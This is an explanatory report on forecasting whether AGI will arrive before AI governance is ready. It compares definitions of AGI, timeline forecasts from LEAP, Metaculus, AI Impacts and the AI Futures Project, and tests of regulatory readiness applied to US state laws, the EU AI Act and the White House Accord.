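# Estimating the chance that AGI arrives before governance is ready

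## What the estimate claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Several companies are trying to build it, while governments are writing laws, setting up regulators and negotiating agreements meant to keep advanced AI under control. Some researchers, forecasters and policy institutes want to know which effort will succeed first, and a few try to estimate the probability that AGI arrives before governance is ready.

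The estimate depends on two thresholds. AGI-class capability means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. Governance readiness means that laws, regulators and agreements can manage AI of a given capability, in this case AGI. Regulating the chatbots of 2026 well is not enough to meet that threshold. Studies define both thresholds differently, so readers need to know a study's definitions to interpret its estimate.

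The arrival date is the day the first threshold is crossed, and the readiness date is the day governance first becomes ready. Nobody knows either date. The claim is only that the arrival date comes before the readiness date, whether by a month or by thirty years.

Readiness may also never come. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development even if they later wanted to, for instance because the necessary hardware had spread too widely or a developer had already released a catastrophically dangerous model. If that happened before adequate institutions existed, there might be no readiness date, and AGI would come first whenever it arrived. If AGI never arrives, the claim is false, no matter how bad governance is.

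### Four terms from forecasting

The estimate is a *subjective probability*, a number for how strongly someone believes, on the evidence they have, that AGI will arrive before governance is ready. It can't be worked out by counting past cases, as the odds of a coin toss can, because there are none. Forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, have similarly put a 5% chance on the United States and China signing a treaty to limit AGI before 2030. If the two countries do sign one, that alone will not prove the forecast bad, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen.

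A *median forecast* of a date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. In a group, the median is also the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and published results often use both senses at once. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave a 50% probability that by 2030 AI would succeed four times in five at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. A median doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is, so two people can both name 2040 even if one is nearly certain of the decade and the other is barely certain of the century.

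A *conditional forecast* is a probability given on the assumption that some other event occurs. The same panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, assuming they do, a median year of 2050 for that agreement. Because the 2050 date excludes the 20% chance that no such agreement comes this century, it is not the year by which these experts think AGI is as likely as not.

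A *resolution criterion* is the written rule that decides whether a forecast event has happened. LEAP panellists forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), this did not count because the models were already out and the rule required a restriction on initial release. The forecast therefore excludes some actions that many readers would describe as a government restricting AI for safety.

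### Three claims it is confused with

The chance of AGI by a given year depends only on when AGI arrives, not on when governance is ready. Suppose that AGI arrives in 2034, and that a working system of national regulators and international inspection has been in place since 2031. Everyone who predicted AGI by 2035 was right, even though AGI did not come before governance was ready. A short timeline makes it more likely that AGI comes first only if governance is not also ready sooner. It might be, because governments that expect AGI soon may hurry.

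The chance that AGI arrives before governance is ready is different from the chance of catastrophe. LEAP panellists estimated how likely AI is to cause a disaster that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and 2% if it is slow. Such a disaster could happen even if governance is ready before AGI arrives. For example, a system well short of AGI might cause it in 2031, the shock might produce effective controls by 2035, and AGI might arrive in 2040 with those controls in force. AGI could also arrive before governance is ready and do no great damage. Someone can therefore consistently hold that AGI is 80% likely to come first and that catastrophe is 10% likely. The two are still connected. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk of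 catastrophe because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

The third is the chance that governance fails at any time. Laws can fail to deal with today's AI, for example by doing little about voice-cloning fraud, and still be ready for AGI when it arrives. Governance can also fail after AGI arrives. If governance is ready in 2033, AGI arrives in 2036 and a new government dismantles the regulator in 2041, governance has failed, perhaps disastrously, but AGI did not come first. The claim concerns only when governance is first ready, so a low probability that AGI comes first does not guarantee that readiness will last.

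### Why governance might lag

Passing laws, negotiating treaties and building regulators all take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and some of the powers that LEAP panellists thought might lead to a first restriction on a model's release took effect only in August 2026. Treaties have taken longer. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that armies first used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915, but a ban on their use followed only in 1925 and a comprehensive convention in 1993. It also notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came 23 years after the first use of nuclear weapons. It cautions that these intervals are observed, while the time available for AI is a conjecture. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its own AI industry, and that durable international governance may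 emerge only after a crisis. European experts were similarly pessimistic in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. Most of them thought robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade highly desirable, but they rated its probability much lower.

Evidence about a new capability also tends to arrive late. Legislators struggle to write rules for something that no one has yet seen working, but once it is in wide use, firms and customers depend on it and resist change. Students of technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that AI systems often reach the top of leading tests within two years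 of a test's release, after which the test no longer measures progress. They add that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. Barnett goes further, saying it may be impossible to know when governments are about to lose their ability to act. None of this makes a lag inevitable. One respondent in the European study called it "an old argument and not universally true", and the American directive of June 2026 gives that view some support, because the government used export controls against particular models without waiting for a treaty. But the directive only cut off foreign access to two models, which is much less than managing AGI would require.

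### Who produces the numbers

Six organisations or teams supply most of the figures that bear on the claim.

- The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign-policy experts in the spring of 2026 how coherent or fragmented AI governance would be in 2035, and Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, give the results.
- The Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions to LEAP every month, on capabilities as well as on government action, and its panel combines AI specialists with superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in earlier forecasting contests.
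- AI Impacts, a research group, surveys published AI researchers about when machines will outperform people, and its 2023 round gave a median of 2047 for machines better than humans at every task, by Sarma and colleagues' account.
- Metaculus collects forecasts from anyone who registers and shows a running community figure for hundreds of separate questions, among them arrival dates and treaties.
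- A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a Delphi study, published in 2026, in which experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk.
- The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, models how soon AI will automate AI research, and one milestone in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than give it up.

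None of the six appears to have asked directly whether AGI will arrive before governance is ready. CFR comes close by asking respondents whether domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI, and only 5% thought so. But that question compares speeds, and institutions can fall behind for ten years and still be ready before AGI if AGI is twenty years off.

Some forecasting platforms have questions about which of two events will come first. On Metaculus, the community gives a 0.5% chance that mind uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, will happen before AGI. A more relevant Metaculus question, *Will the control problem be solved*, was about whether the the technical problem of keeping an advanced AI under human control would be solved before "weak" AGI was created. At one point, 211 forecasters gave this a 1% chance. Someone who accepts that forecast and believes that governance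 cannot be ready without a solution to the control problem would have to put the chance that weak AGI comes before governance readiness at 99% or more. The figure does not carry over to AGI-class capability, because weak AGI is a lower bar. Others will also think that governments could manage AGI without a full technical solution, for example by strictly limiting who may build or run it.

Most governance questions have a calendar deadline rather than one tied to the arrival of AGI. The question about a treaty between the United States and China, forecast at 5%, is an example. If AGI arrived in 2028 and the two countries signed in 2029, the question would resolve as "yes" although AGI had come first. Metaculus also has questions about the world "five years after AGI", which do tie the outcome to the arrival date. The forecast for one of them is a 1% chance that an AI windfall clause, a promise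 by a company to share extraordinary profits from AI, will have come into effect by then. A question about governance at the moment of arrival could take the same form. Its author would need two resolution criteria, one for AGI and one for readiness. The readiness criterion would be harder to write, because the ability to manage AGI is harder to observe than a signed treaty or a funded agency.

Some institutions doubt that estimating a probability is the right goal. One briefing paper on AGI timelines and policy preparedness, in the World Economic Forum's *Network of Global Future Councils*, concludes that the challenge is to prepare for AGI rather than predict it. Sarma and colleagues would keep the forecasts but recommend conditional questions about how the expected dates would change under different policies, because officials can learn little from a bare probability about whether a given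 decision would alter it.

### The brief "AGI Policy Readiness by 2027"

Josephine Schwab's short brief *AGI Policy Readiness by 2027* (2025), announced on the Effective Altruism Forum on November 11, 2025, is one attempt to address the race itself. It starts from the technical forecasts of *AI 2027* and adds a second dimension, the capacity of institutions to adapt. The brief has three scenarios. In "Adaptive Governance", a crisis occurs and governments respond rapidly. In "Structural Inertia", institutions lag and rules stay fragmented. In "Bifurcated Governance", some regions choose precaution and others choose competition.

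Schwab describes the method as a conditional-probability framework for estimating how likely policy is to keep pace with capability growth. The announcement gives no probabilities but links to a slide presentation of the model. In general, a forecaster using this kind of method assigns a probability to each scenario, estimates the chance that policy keeps pace within each one, multiplies each pair and adds the products. As an invented example, the three scenarios might have probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, with chances of keeping pace of 60%, 10% and 25%. The products are 18%, 5% and 5%, which add up to 28%. Halving the 60% would lower the total to 19%. Most of the result therefore depends on a single judgement, for which there is little direct evidence, about how well governments would respond after a crisis.

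The method makes such judgements visible, so a critic can dispute one without rejecting the rest. But it works only if the scenarios do not overlap and together cover every possibility, and Schwab's three may not meet either condition. A crisis could provoke a rapid response in Europe and none in the United States, which would fit both the first scenario and the third. The scenarios also have no obvious place for governments that prepare in time without a crisis.

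Governance can keep pace with AI and still not be ready before AGI arrives. If an AGI-class system causes the crisis in "Adaptive Governance", even an excellent response comes too late to be first, and this is the most hopeful of the three scenarios. Whether "Bifurcated Governance" counts as readiness depends on whether careful regulation in one region can manage a system that a company builds in another.

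## What counts as AGI-class capability, and when forecasters expect it

Forecasts of AGI made since 2023 range from 2027 to 2116. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, but their forecasts also refer to different systems, so an arrival date means little unless the reader knows which system it describes.

### The main thresholds

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports a 2023 AI Impacts survey that gave AI researchers two definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" exists when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what was feasible, not what had been adopted.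 Both definitions include physical work, such as wiring a house.

Under LEAP's definition, an AI system counts as AGI if it is commercially available and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance, so it does not rise as people get better at working with AI. This threshold is the closest of all to AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, though it is stricter because it requires every mainly non-physical occupation.

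Metaculus uses tests that somebody could actually run. A commenter on the prediction-market question *In what year will we have AGI?* summarises them. One unified system must do all of the following:

- pass a long Turing test in which informed judges try to expose the machine
- put together a model car from the instructions written for people
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects
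- solve 90% of the programming problems in a collection called APPS at the first attempt.

The AI Futures Project tracks milestones on the way to full automation. The earliest is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep over its human programmers if it had to choose. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on two later ones. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

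### A system that excels at mathematics and coding

An AI system could prove new theorems and write excellent software but still fail at some office work, such as seeing a complicated insurance claim through two months of phone calls and missing documents. Sarma and colleagues note that such uneven ability may last rather than develop into general competence.

This system is an Automated Coder. It may also be a Superhuman AI Researcher if it is as good at choosing experiments as at carrying them out. Failing at insurance claims doesn't rule this out, because they have little to do with AI research. The system is not TED-AI. It is also not high-level machine intelligence, because a single failed task disqualifies it.

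Under LEAP's test, a system must be able to do at least 90% of the tasks in every occupation. A system that can't do 8% of the tasks in each office job can still qualify, but one that can't do 40% of a claims handler's tasks fails, even if it can do everything in every other job. A system also fails if it costs six times as much as the people it would replace, or if its developer never sells it.

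Under Metaculus's criteria, the insurance claim is irrelevant because none of the four tests involves office work, but failing the model car test could disqualify the system. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calls these criteria too strict because they require robotics, which lags behind, and too loose because they leave out long projects and original scientific insight. An AI could meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

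Another approach is to score AI systems on a scale instead of asking whether they are AGI. Sarma and colleagues describe a framework by Hendrycks and others that scores AI in ten areas of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe weaknesses in long-term memory. This kind of scoring shows how uneven AI's abilities are, but a forecaster who wants an arrival date must still decide what score counts as AGI.

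| Threshold | Does the system qualify? | When forecasters expect the threshold | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | No | 50% by 2047 | October 2023 |
| Full automation of labor | No, if any occupation depends on the work it fails at | 50% by 2116 | October 2023 |
| LEAP's AGI | Only if it fails at no more than a tenth of the tasks in any job | 50% by about 2057 | April–May 2026 |
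| Metaculus's "general AI" | Only if it can also hold a conversation and build the car | 50% by September 2032 | March 2026 |
| Automated Coder | Yes | 50% by mid-2028 (one forecaster) | April 2026 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| TED-AI | No | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |

### Where the dates come from

The AI Impacts figures are now dated. Grace and colleagues collected them in October 2023, in a survey of 2,778 researchers. They fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year in which the average curve for high-level machine intelligence reaches 50%. That curve reaches 10% in 2027, while the curve for full automation of labor reaches 10% only in 2037. A year earlier, the 50% dates were 2060 for high-level machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation of labor.

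LEAP's 2050 is conditional on the panel recognising AGI before 2100, which had an 80% chance. On the same condition, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 0.8 removes the condition:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%.

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. That is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), which puts the date at about 2057. This date is approximate because it assumes a steady rise between 2050 and 2065 and combines median answers that may come from different people. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance reaches 50% after 2047.

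The Metaculus median for "general AI" was September 2032 in a copy of the question that Longterm Wiki stored in March 2026. In October 2025, when the median was June 2033, the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median was about 2070 in 2020. It has moved much earlier since then, though 80,000 Hours found that it moved two years later over the year to February 2026. In mid-2026, the Metaculus estimate for "weakly general" AI, a separate question with a lower bar, was May 30, 2028.

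Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the "general AI" criteria, has shown a mean forecast of 2036. A few very late dates pull a mean upwards but barely affect a median, so Manifold and a site that reports a median could show different years even if their forecasters held the same beliefs.

Some readers have made a similar mistake with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The project's forecasts have since moved several times. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported little further change.

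The November update changed much more. Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest on the team, had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all the forecasters on the team think it will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

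Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. When they kept only the runs of their existing model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. When they extended the trend in how much AI company staff say AI speeds up their work, they got mid-2028. Most of the other methods gave dates in the second half of 2027. Several of these methods rely on the same METR estimate or on staff's own reports, so the dates do not independently confirm one another. The team also says it published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though it doubts that any would overturn the main conclusion.

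### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Researchers in the same survey gave both answers, 2047 and 2116, in the same month, so new evidence or a different group of experts cannot explain the 69-year gap. Yet the two definitions describe almost the same thing. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. They note that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have led respondents to think of obstacles. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two more reasons. Respondents may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or they may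 have forecast when employers would adopt the machines despite being instructed not to. The 69-year gap therefore shows how much the choice of question can change a forecast, but it does not measure how much harder jobs are to automate than tasks.

It is harder to tell how much of the roughly 25-year gap between Metaculus and LEAP comes from different definitions and how much from different forecasters. Sarma and colleagues think that platforms' need for concrete, checkable criteria narrows the target and so tends to produce earlier dates. But 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

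Differences in definition explain even less of the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project. TED-AI demands more ability, since it must beat the top experts rather than professionals at the 90th percentile. If definitions were the main cause, TED-AI should have the later date. Instead, Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while LEAP's median expert gives its less demanding standard about a 20% chance of being met by 2039. LEAP also sets a price limit and requires the system to be on sale, but those conditions would have to delay recognition by more than a decade to close the gap. LEAP's experts answered six months before METR's estimate appeared, which may account for part of the difference, though the AI Futures Project already expected automated coding within a few years when LEAP ran its survey.

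Forecasts also differ widely between groups that used the same definition. 80,000 Hours compares three groups that all used Metaculus's criteria. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters with more interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030 when asked in 2023, and the Metaculus community gave 25% by 2029 in February 2026. Some of the gap of almost twenty years is due to when the forecasts were made, since the tournament took place before ChatGPT appeared.

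The debate after the November update is a better test because everyone was discussing the same milestones and evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz expects TED-AI to follow quickly once such a researcher exists, since it could work on building better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers TED-AI unlikely by the end of 2027 and disputes two steps in the reasoning.

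Sceptics argue that automating AI research may not quickly produce expertise in other fields, because AI will need data from those fields, which may be slow to collect however good the research is. Tadepalli finds this plausible but does not fully endorse it, and notes that METR's report is not evidence either way, because METR studied only AI research. The hypothetical system that fails at insurance claims would be an example of AI that automates AI research but lacks expertise elsewhere.

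The other disagreement is about how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. Tadepalli thinks that extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of it as AI does. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made their own work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to use the newest AI rather than an older model. By Tadepalli's calculation, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. A sharper definition of TED-AI would not settle either disagreement, but both sides would learn a good deal from measuring how much work researchers complete with and without AI.

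Sarma and colleagues had already concluded that definitions cause some of the disagreement, but that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Nobody has measured how much of the disagreement comes from definitions. On this evidence, definitions and wording can shift a forecast date by decades, and forecasters who agree on a definition can still be ten or twenty years apart.

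### Which threshold matters for governance

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of an AI capability into three stages. *Capability existence* begins when a system first has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* comes when widely used products and workflows include it. *Societal transformation* begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a significant scale. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

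The thresholds apply to different stages of AI development and deployment. A Superhuman AI Researcher could exist for months without the public knowing. Metaculus requires a public announcement, and LEAP requires a product on the market, which is close to deployment. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, although the survey question was only about feasibility.

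The time between the stages is uncertain. Productivity across American manufacturing did not rise until two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release, and a sufficiently capable AI might help speed up its own deployment.

The stage that matters depends on the harm. A labour ministry can watch employment figures and adjust as firms adopt AI, so it can plan around the date of deployment. A security agency may have to act as soon as the capability exists. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the method for training a Superhuman AI Researcher, and perhaps the model itself. The theft could happen before any commercial release, while LEAP's panel still agreed that AGI had not arrived.

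Systems much weaker than AGI may also cause serious harm. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panellists about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 50% chance of happening by 2035. That implies about a 31% chance by 2035, compared with less than 20% for AGI. Panellists most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, neither of which requires a system that can do every office job.

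AI could transform society before it meets a formal definition of AGI. LEAP's experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. On average, they gave a 70% chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity. They put the chance of AGI by 2040, on LEAP's own definition, at only a little over 20%. The first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, but that doesn't explain so large a gap. Many of these experts evidently expect AI to transform society without meeting the test for AGI.

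Other harms may come after the milestone. If the first system to match professionals in every office job cost fifty times as much as they do, it would displace few of them until the price fell. LEAP's cost cap would delay the arrival date in that case, but TED-AI has no such cap.

The choice of threshold affects policy advice as well as forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite 2024 wargames in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Several leading AI companies avoid the problem by tying their safety measures to particular dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, instead of to general intelligence. Governments can also limit the computing power used in training, which is easier to observe. Sarma and colleagues consider this crude, because the same amount of computing can produce systems of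 very different ability and developers can design their training to stay just below a limit.

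## What counts as governance being ready, and when experts expect it

People disagree about what would make governance ready at least as much as they disagree about what would count as AGI. Under one definition, a law aimed at the most advanced AI models is enough, and California has had one since January 2026. Another definition requires the United States and China to obey the same enforceable rules, which may never happen. Experts have rated how prepared governments are, how coherent governance will be in 2035 and how likely particular treaties are, but the main surveys include no question about when governance will be ready.

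### Four tests of readiness

Most judgements about readiness rely on one of four tests:

- **Existence:** a rule is in force, or a public body is at work. This is the easiest test to check, because anyone can look up a law.
- **Enforcement:** an authority has the legal power to make developers comply, and enough money and staff to use that power.
- **Pace:** rules and regulators keep up with AI, so that officials who understood last year's models also understand this year's.
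- **Common rules:** the major states follow the same rules, so developers can't escape them by moving abroad and governments needn't fear that a rival is ignoring them.

Governance can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. A treaty between the United States and China could set common rules without providing any inspectors. A well-staffed national regulator could keep pace with every new model while other countries did nothing. Even governance that passed all four tests might not be ready for AGI, because the rules could be badly designed.

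Enforcement often depends on budgets. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main body for testing advanced AI, so the United States meets any standard that only requires a technical agency to exist. But IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. IFP says this would help the government understand and respond to AI that automates AI research.

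### The tests applied to four sets of rules

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the trade publication The Paypers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

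Both laws mainly produce information. That helps, but an official who learns of a serious incident within 72 hours still needs the expertise to understand it and the power to act on it. The two states also set different reporting deadlines, so the rules are not fully uniform even within the United States.

The EU's AI Act is stronger on enforcement. Since August 2026, Article 93 has allowed the European Commission to tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. The Act also sets the same rules in 27 countries, but not in the United States or China. Its main weakness is that the process was slow. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and didn't get these powers until five years later.

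The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much faster and much weaker. Companies signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026, but its commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline does not break the law. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the accord is not specifically about AI that surpasses people. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

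| Rules | Existence | Enforcement | Pace | Common rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Limited, mostly disclosure | Incident reports within 15 days | One American state |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Fines, small for the companies affected | Incident reports within 72 hours | One American state |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in stages | Strong on paper, including power over releases | Five years from proposal to those powers | 27 countries, without the US or China |
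| White House Accord | Yes, as a set of promises | None in law | Four months from signature to first standards | Six American companies |

The EU does better on enforcement and common rules, while the Accord does better on pace, partly because voluntary promises need no legislature. The American directive of June 2026, which cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, was quick and binding because the government already had export-control powers. None of the four sets of rules passes every test, and none would on its own show that governments could manage AGI.

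### Readiness as a list of company practices

Before any of these rules were in force, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked experts whether companies trying to build AGI should follow each of 50 practices (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*). They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society in April and May 2023, and 51 replied.

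On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice. Several practices had 98% agreement, including assessing risks before releasing a model, testing it for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders audit it. Overall, staff of AI companies supported the practices more than academics or people in civil society did.

Respondents agreed less strongly with some practices that would involve rivals or governments. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the average was 1.9 for assessing risks before release, but 0.9 for notifying a government before release, 0.7 for letting companies scrutinise one another and 0.4 for notifying other companies. These averages are still positive, but governments that hope to manage AGI would need some of the information these practices would provide.

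A company can use such a list to find gaps in its own procedures, as Schuett and colleagues suggest. It is less useful for judging whether governance is ready, because the experts said what companies should do, not whether companies were doing it. A new competitor could also ignore all 50 practices.

The list may still be relevant to how governance becomes ready. Schuett and colleagues describe a path in which companies try out different practices, the best ones spread, standards bodies adopt them and legislators turn the standards into law. Events since 2023 loosely fit this path. Incident reporting was a proposal in the research literature in 2023 and is now a legal duty in California. Outside auditing is one of the promises in the White House Accord.

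### How prepared authorities seem now

Some surveys directly cover whether public authorities are prepared for AI. Between February and May 2024, the United Nations surveyed officials, businesses, academics, civil-society groups and UN staff about 28 global risks for its *Global Risk Report* (2024). It kept 1,111 of the 1,786 responses. Respondents rated how well multilateral institutions could identify a risk before it became a significant threat, reduce its likelihood and limit the damage, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

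AI and other frontier technologies scored 4.1 overall, compared with an average of 4.3 for all risks. Most of the difference came from identification, where AI scored 4.2 and the average risk 4.7. Respondents thought institutions were less able to spot AI risks early than most other risks, and governments need that ability to pass the pace test. Identification was still the highest of AI's three scores. AI scored 4.1 on limiting damage, which matched the average, and 4.0 on reducing the likelihood.

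The UN survey is weak evidence about AGI. Its definition of AI risk includes bias, inequality and misinformation, which already exist. Each respondent rated the institutions on only five randomly chosen risks, so about 200 people at most would have rated them on AI. All the overall scores fell between 3.6 and 4.8, close to the middle of the scale. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, writes in the preface that the world remains "dangerously unprepared", but a score of 4.1 out of 7 sounds less dire than that.

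Risk experts surveyed by the insurer AXA were more pessimistic. In 2023, only 7% of almost 3,500 experts said that public authorities were ready for AI, and 16% said that companies were (Insurance Journal, 2023). AI ranked fourth among emerging risks that year, but by 2026 it had overtaken climate change as the experts' top concern, according to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026). In the latest figures, reported in Insurance Business' *AI tops AXA's risk ranking* (2026), 9% of experts who named AI as a top risk thought that authorities were well prepared.

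The change from 7% to 9% doesn't show that governments have improved, because the 2026 figure covers only experts who named AI as a top risk, and "well prepared" may be a higher standard than "ready". The experts are also an unusual group, since 82% of the 3,595 in the 2025 survey worked at AXA, mainly in risk management (AXA, 2025).

Members of the public were more confident in the 2025 survey, in which 33% considered national authorities prepared for AI risks. The share was almost the same for climate change (32%) and geopolitical tensions (33%), and it exceeded half for only three of the 25 risks, so much of their doubt seems to be about governments in general.

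### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

CFR asked about 2035 instead of the present. Between April 30 and June 16, 2026, it emailed its individual and corporate members, along with members of the Council of Councils, a CFR-run network of foreign-policy institutes. It received 362 responses, of which 237 covered every section and 119 covered only the first two.

Brandt and Segal acknowledge that the sample is far from representative. Among those who gave personal details, 84% were based in North America, 41% were at least 65 years old and only 1% were under 35. Nearly three-quarters rated their knowledge of international relations highly, but only 39% did so for technical developments in AI. These respondents are well placed to judge whether governments will cooperate, but may be less able to judge how quickly AI will improve, which also affects whether institutions can keep up.

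The first governance question in CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, used a slider from 0 to 100. A 0 meant that all major countries would follow common rules with enforcement mechanisms, and 100 meant that each would have its own competing framework. Brandt and Segal reversed the scale when they published the results, so a high score now means coherent governance. On this scale, the mean was 32 and the median 29 (68 and 71 on the original slider). More than 80% of respondents gave a score below 50, and 52% gave one below 30.

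This is the clearest expert judgement on the common-rules test, and it is pessimistic. But the score of 29 is a position between two extremes, not a 29% chance of coherent governance, and CFR did not say how far along the scale governance would have to be to manage AGI. Two respondents might both choose 30, one imagining worldwide rules that nobody enforces and the other imagining strict rules that only American allies follow. The second arrangement might control AGI much better.

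In a later question on the pace test, CFR asked how well "domestic institutions in different countries", such as regulators, courts and civic infrastructure, would have kept pace with AI capabilities by 2035. The possible answers were badly lagging, mostly lagging, neither lagging nor keeping pace, mostly keeping pace, and broadly keeping pace. Only 5% chose a positive answer, which is about 12 people if everyone who completed the survey answered this question.

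CFR's two pages describe this result differently. The full results say that 5% believed institutions "were keeping pace", which sounds like a judgement about 2026. In the shorter account, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal say that 5% expect institutions to keep up in future. The second description matches the questionnaire, which asked about 2035.

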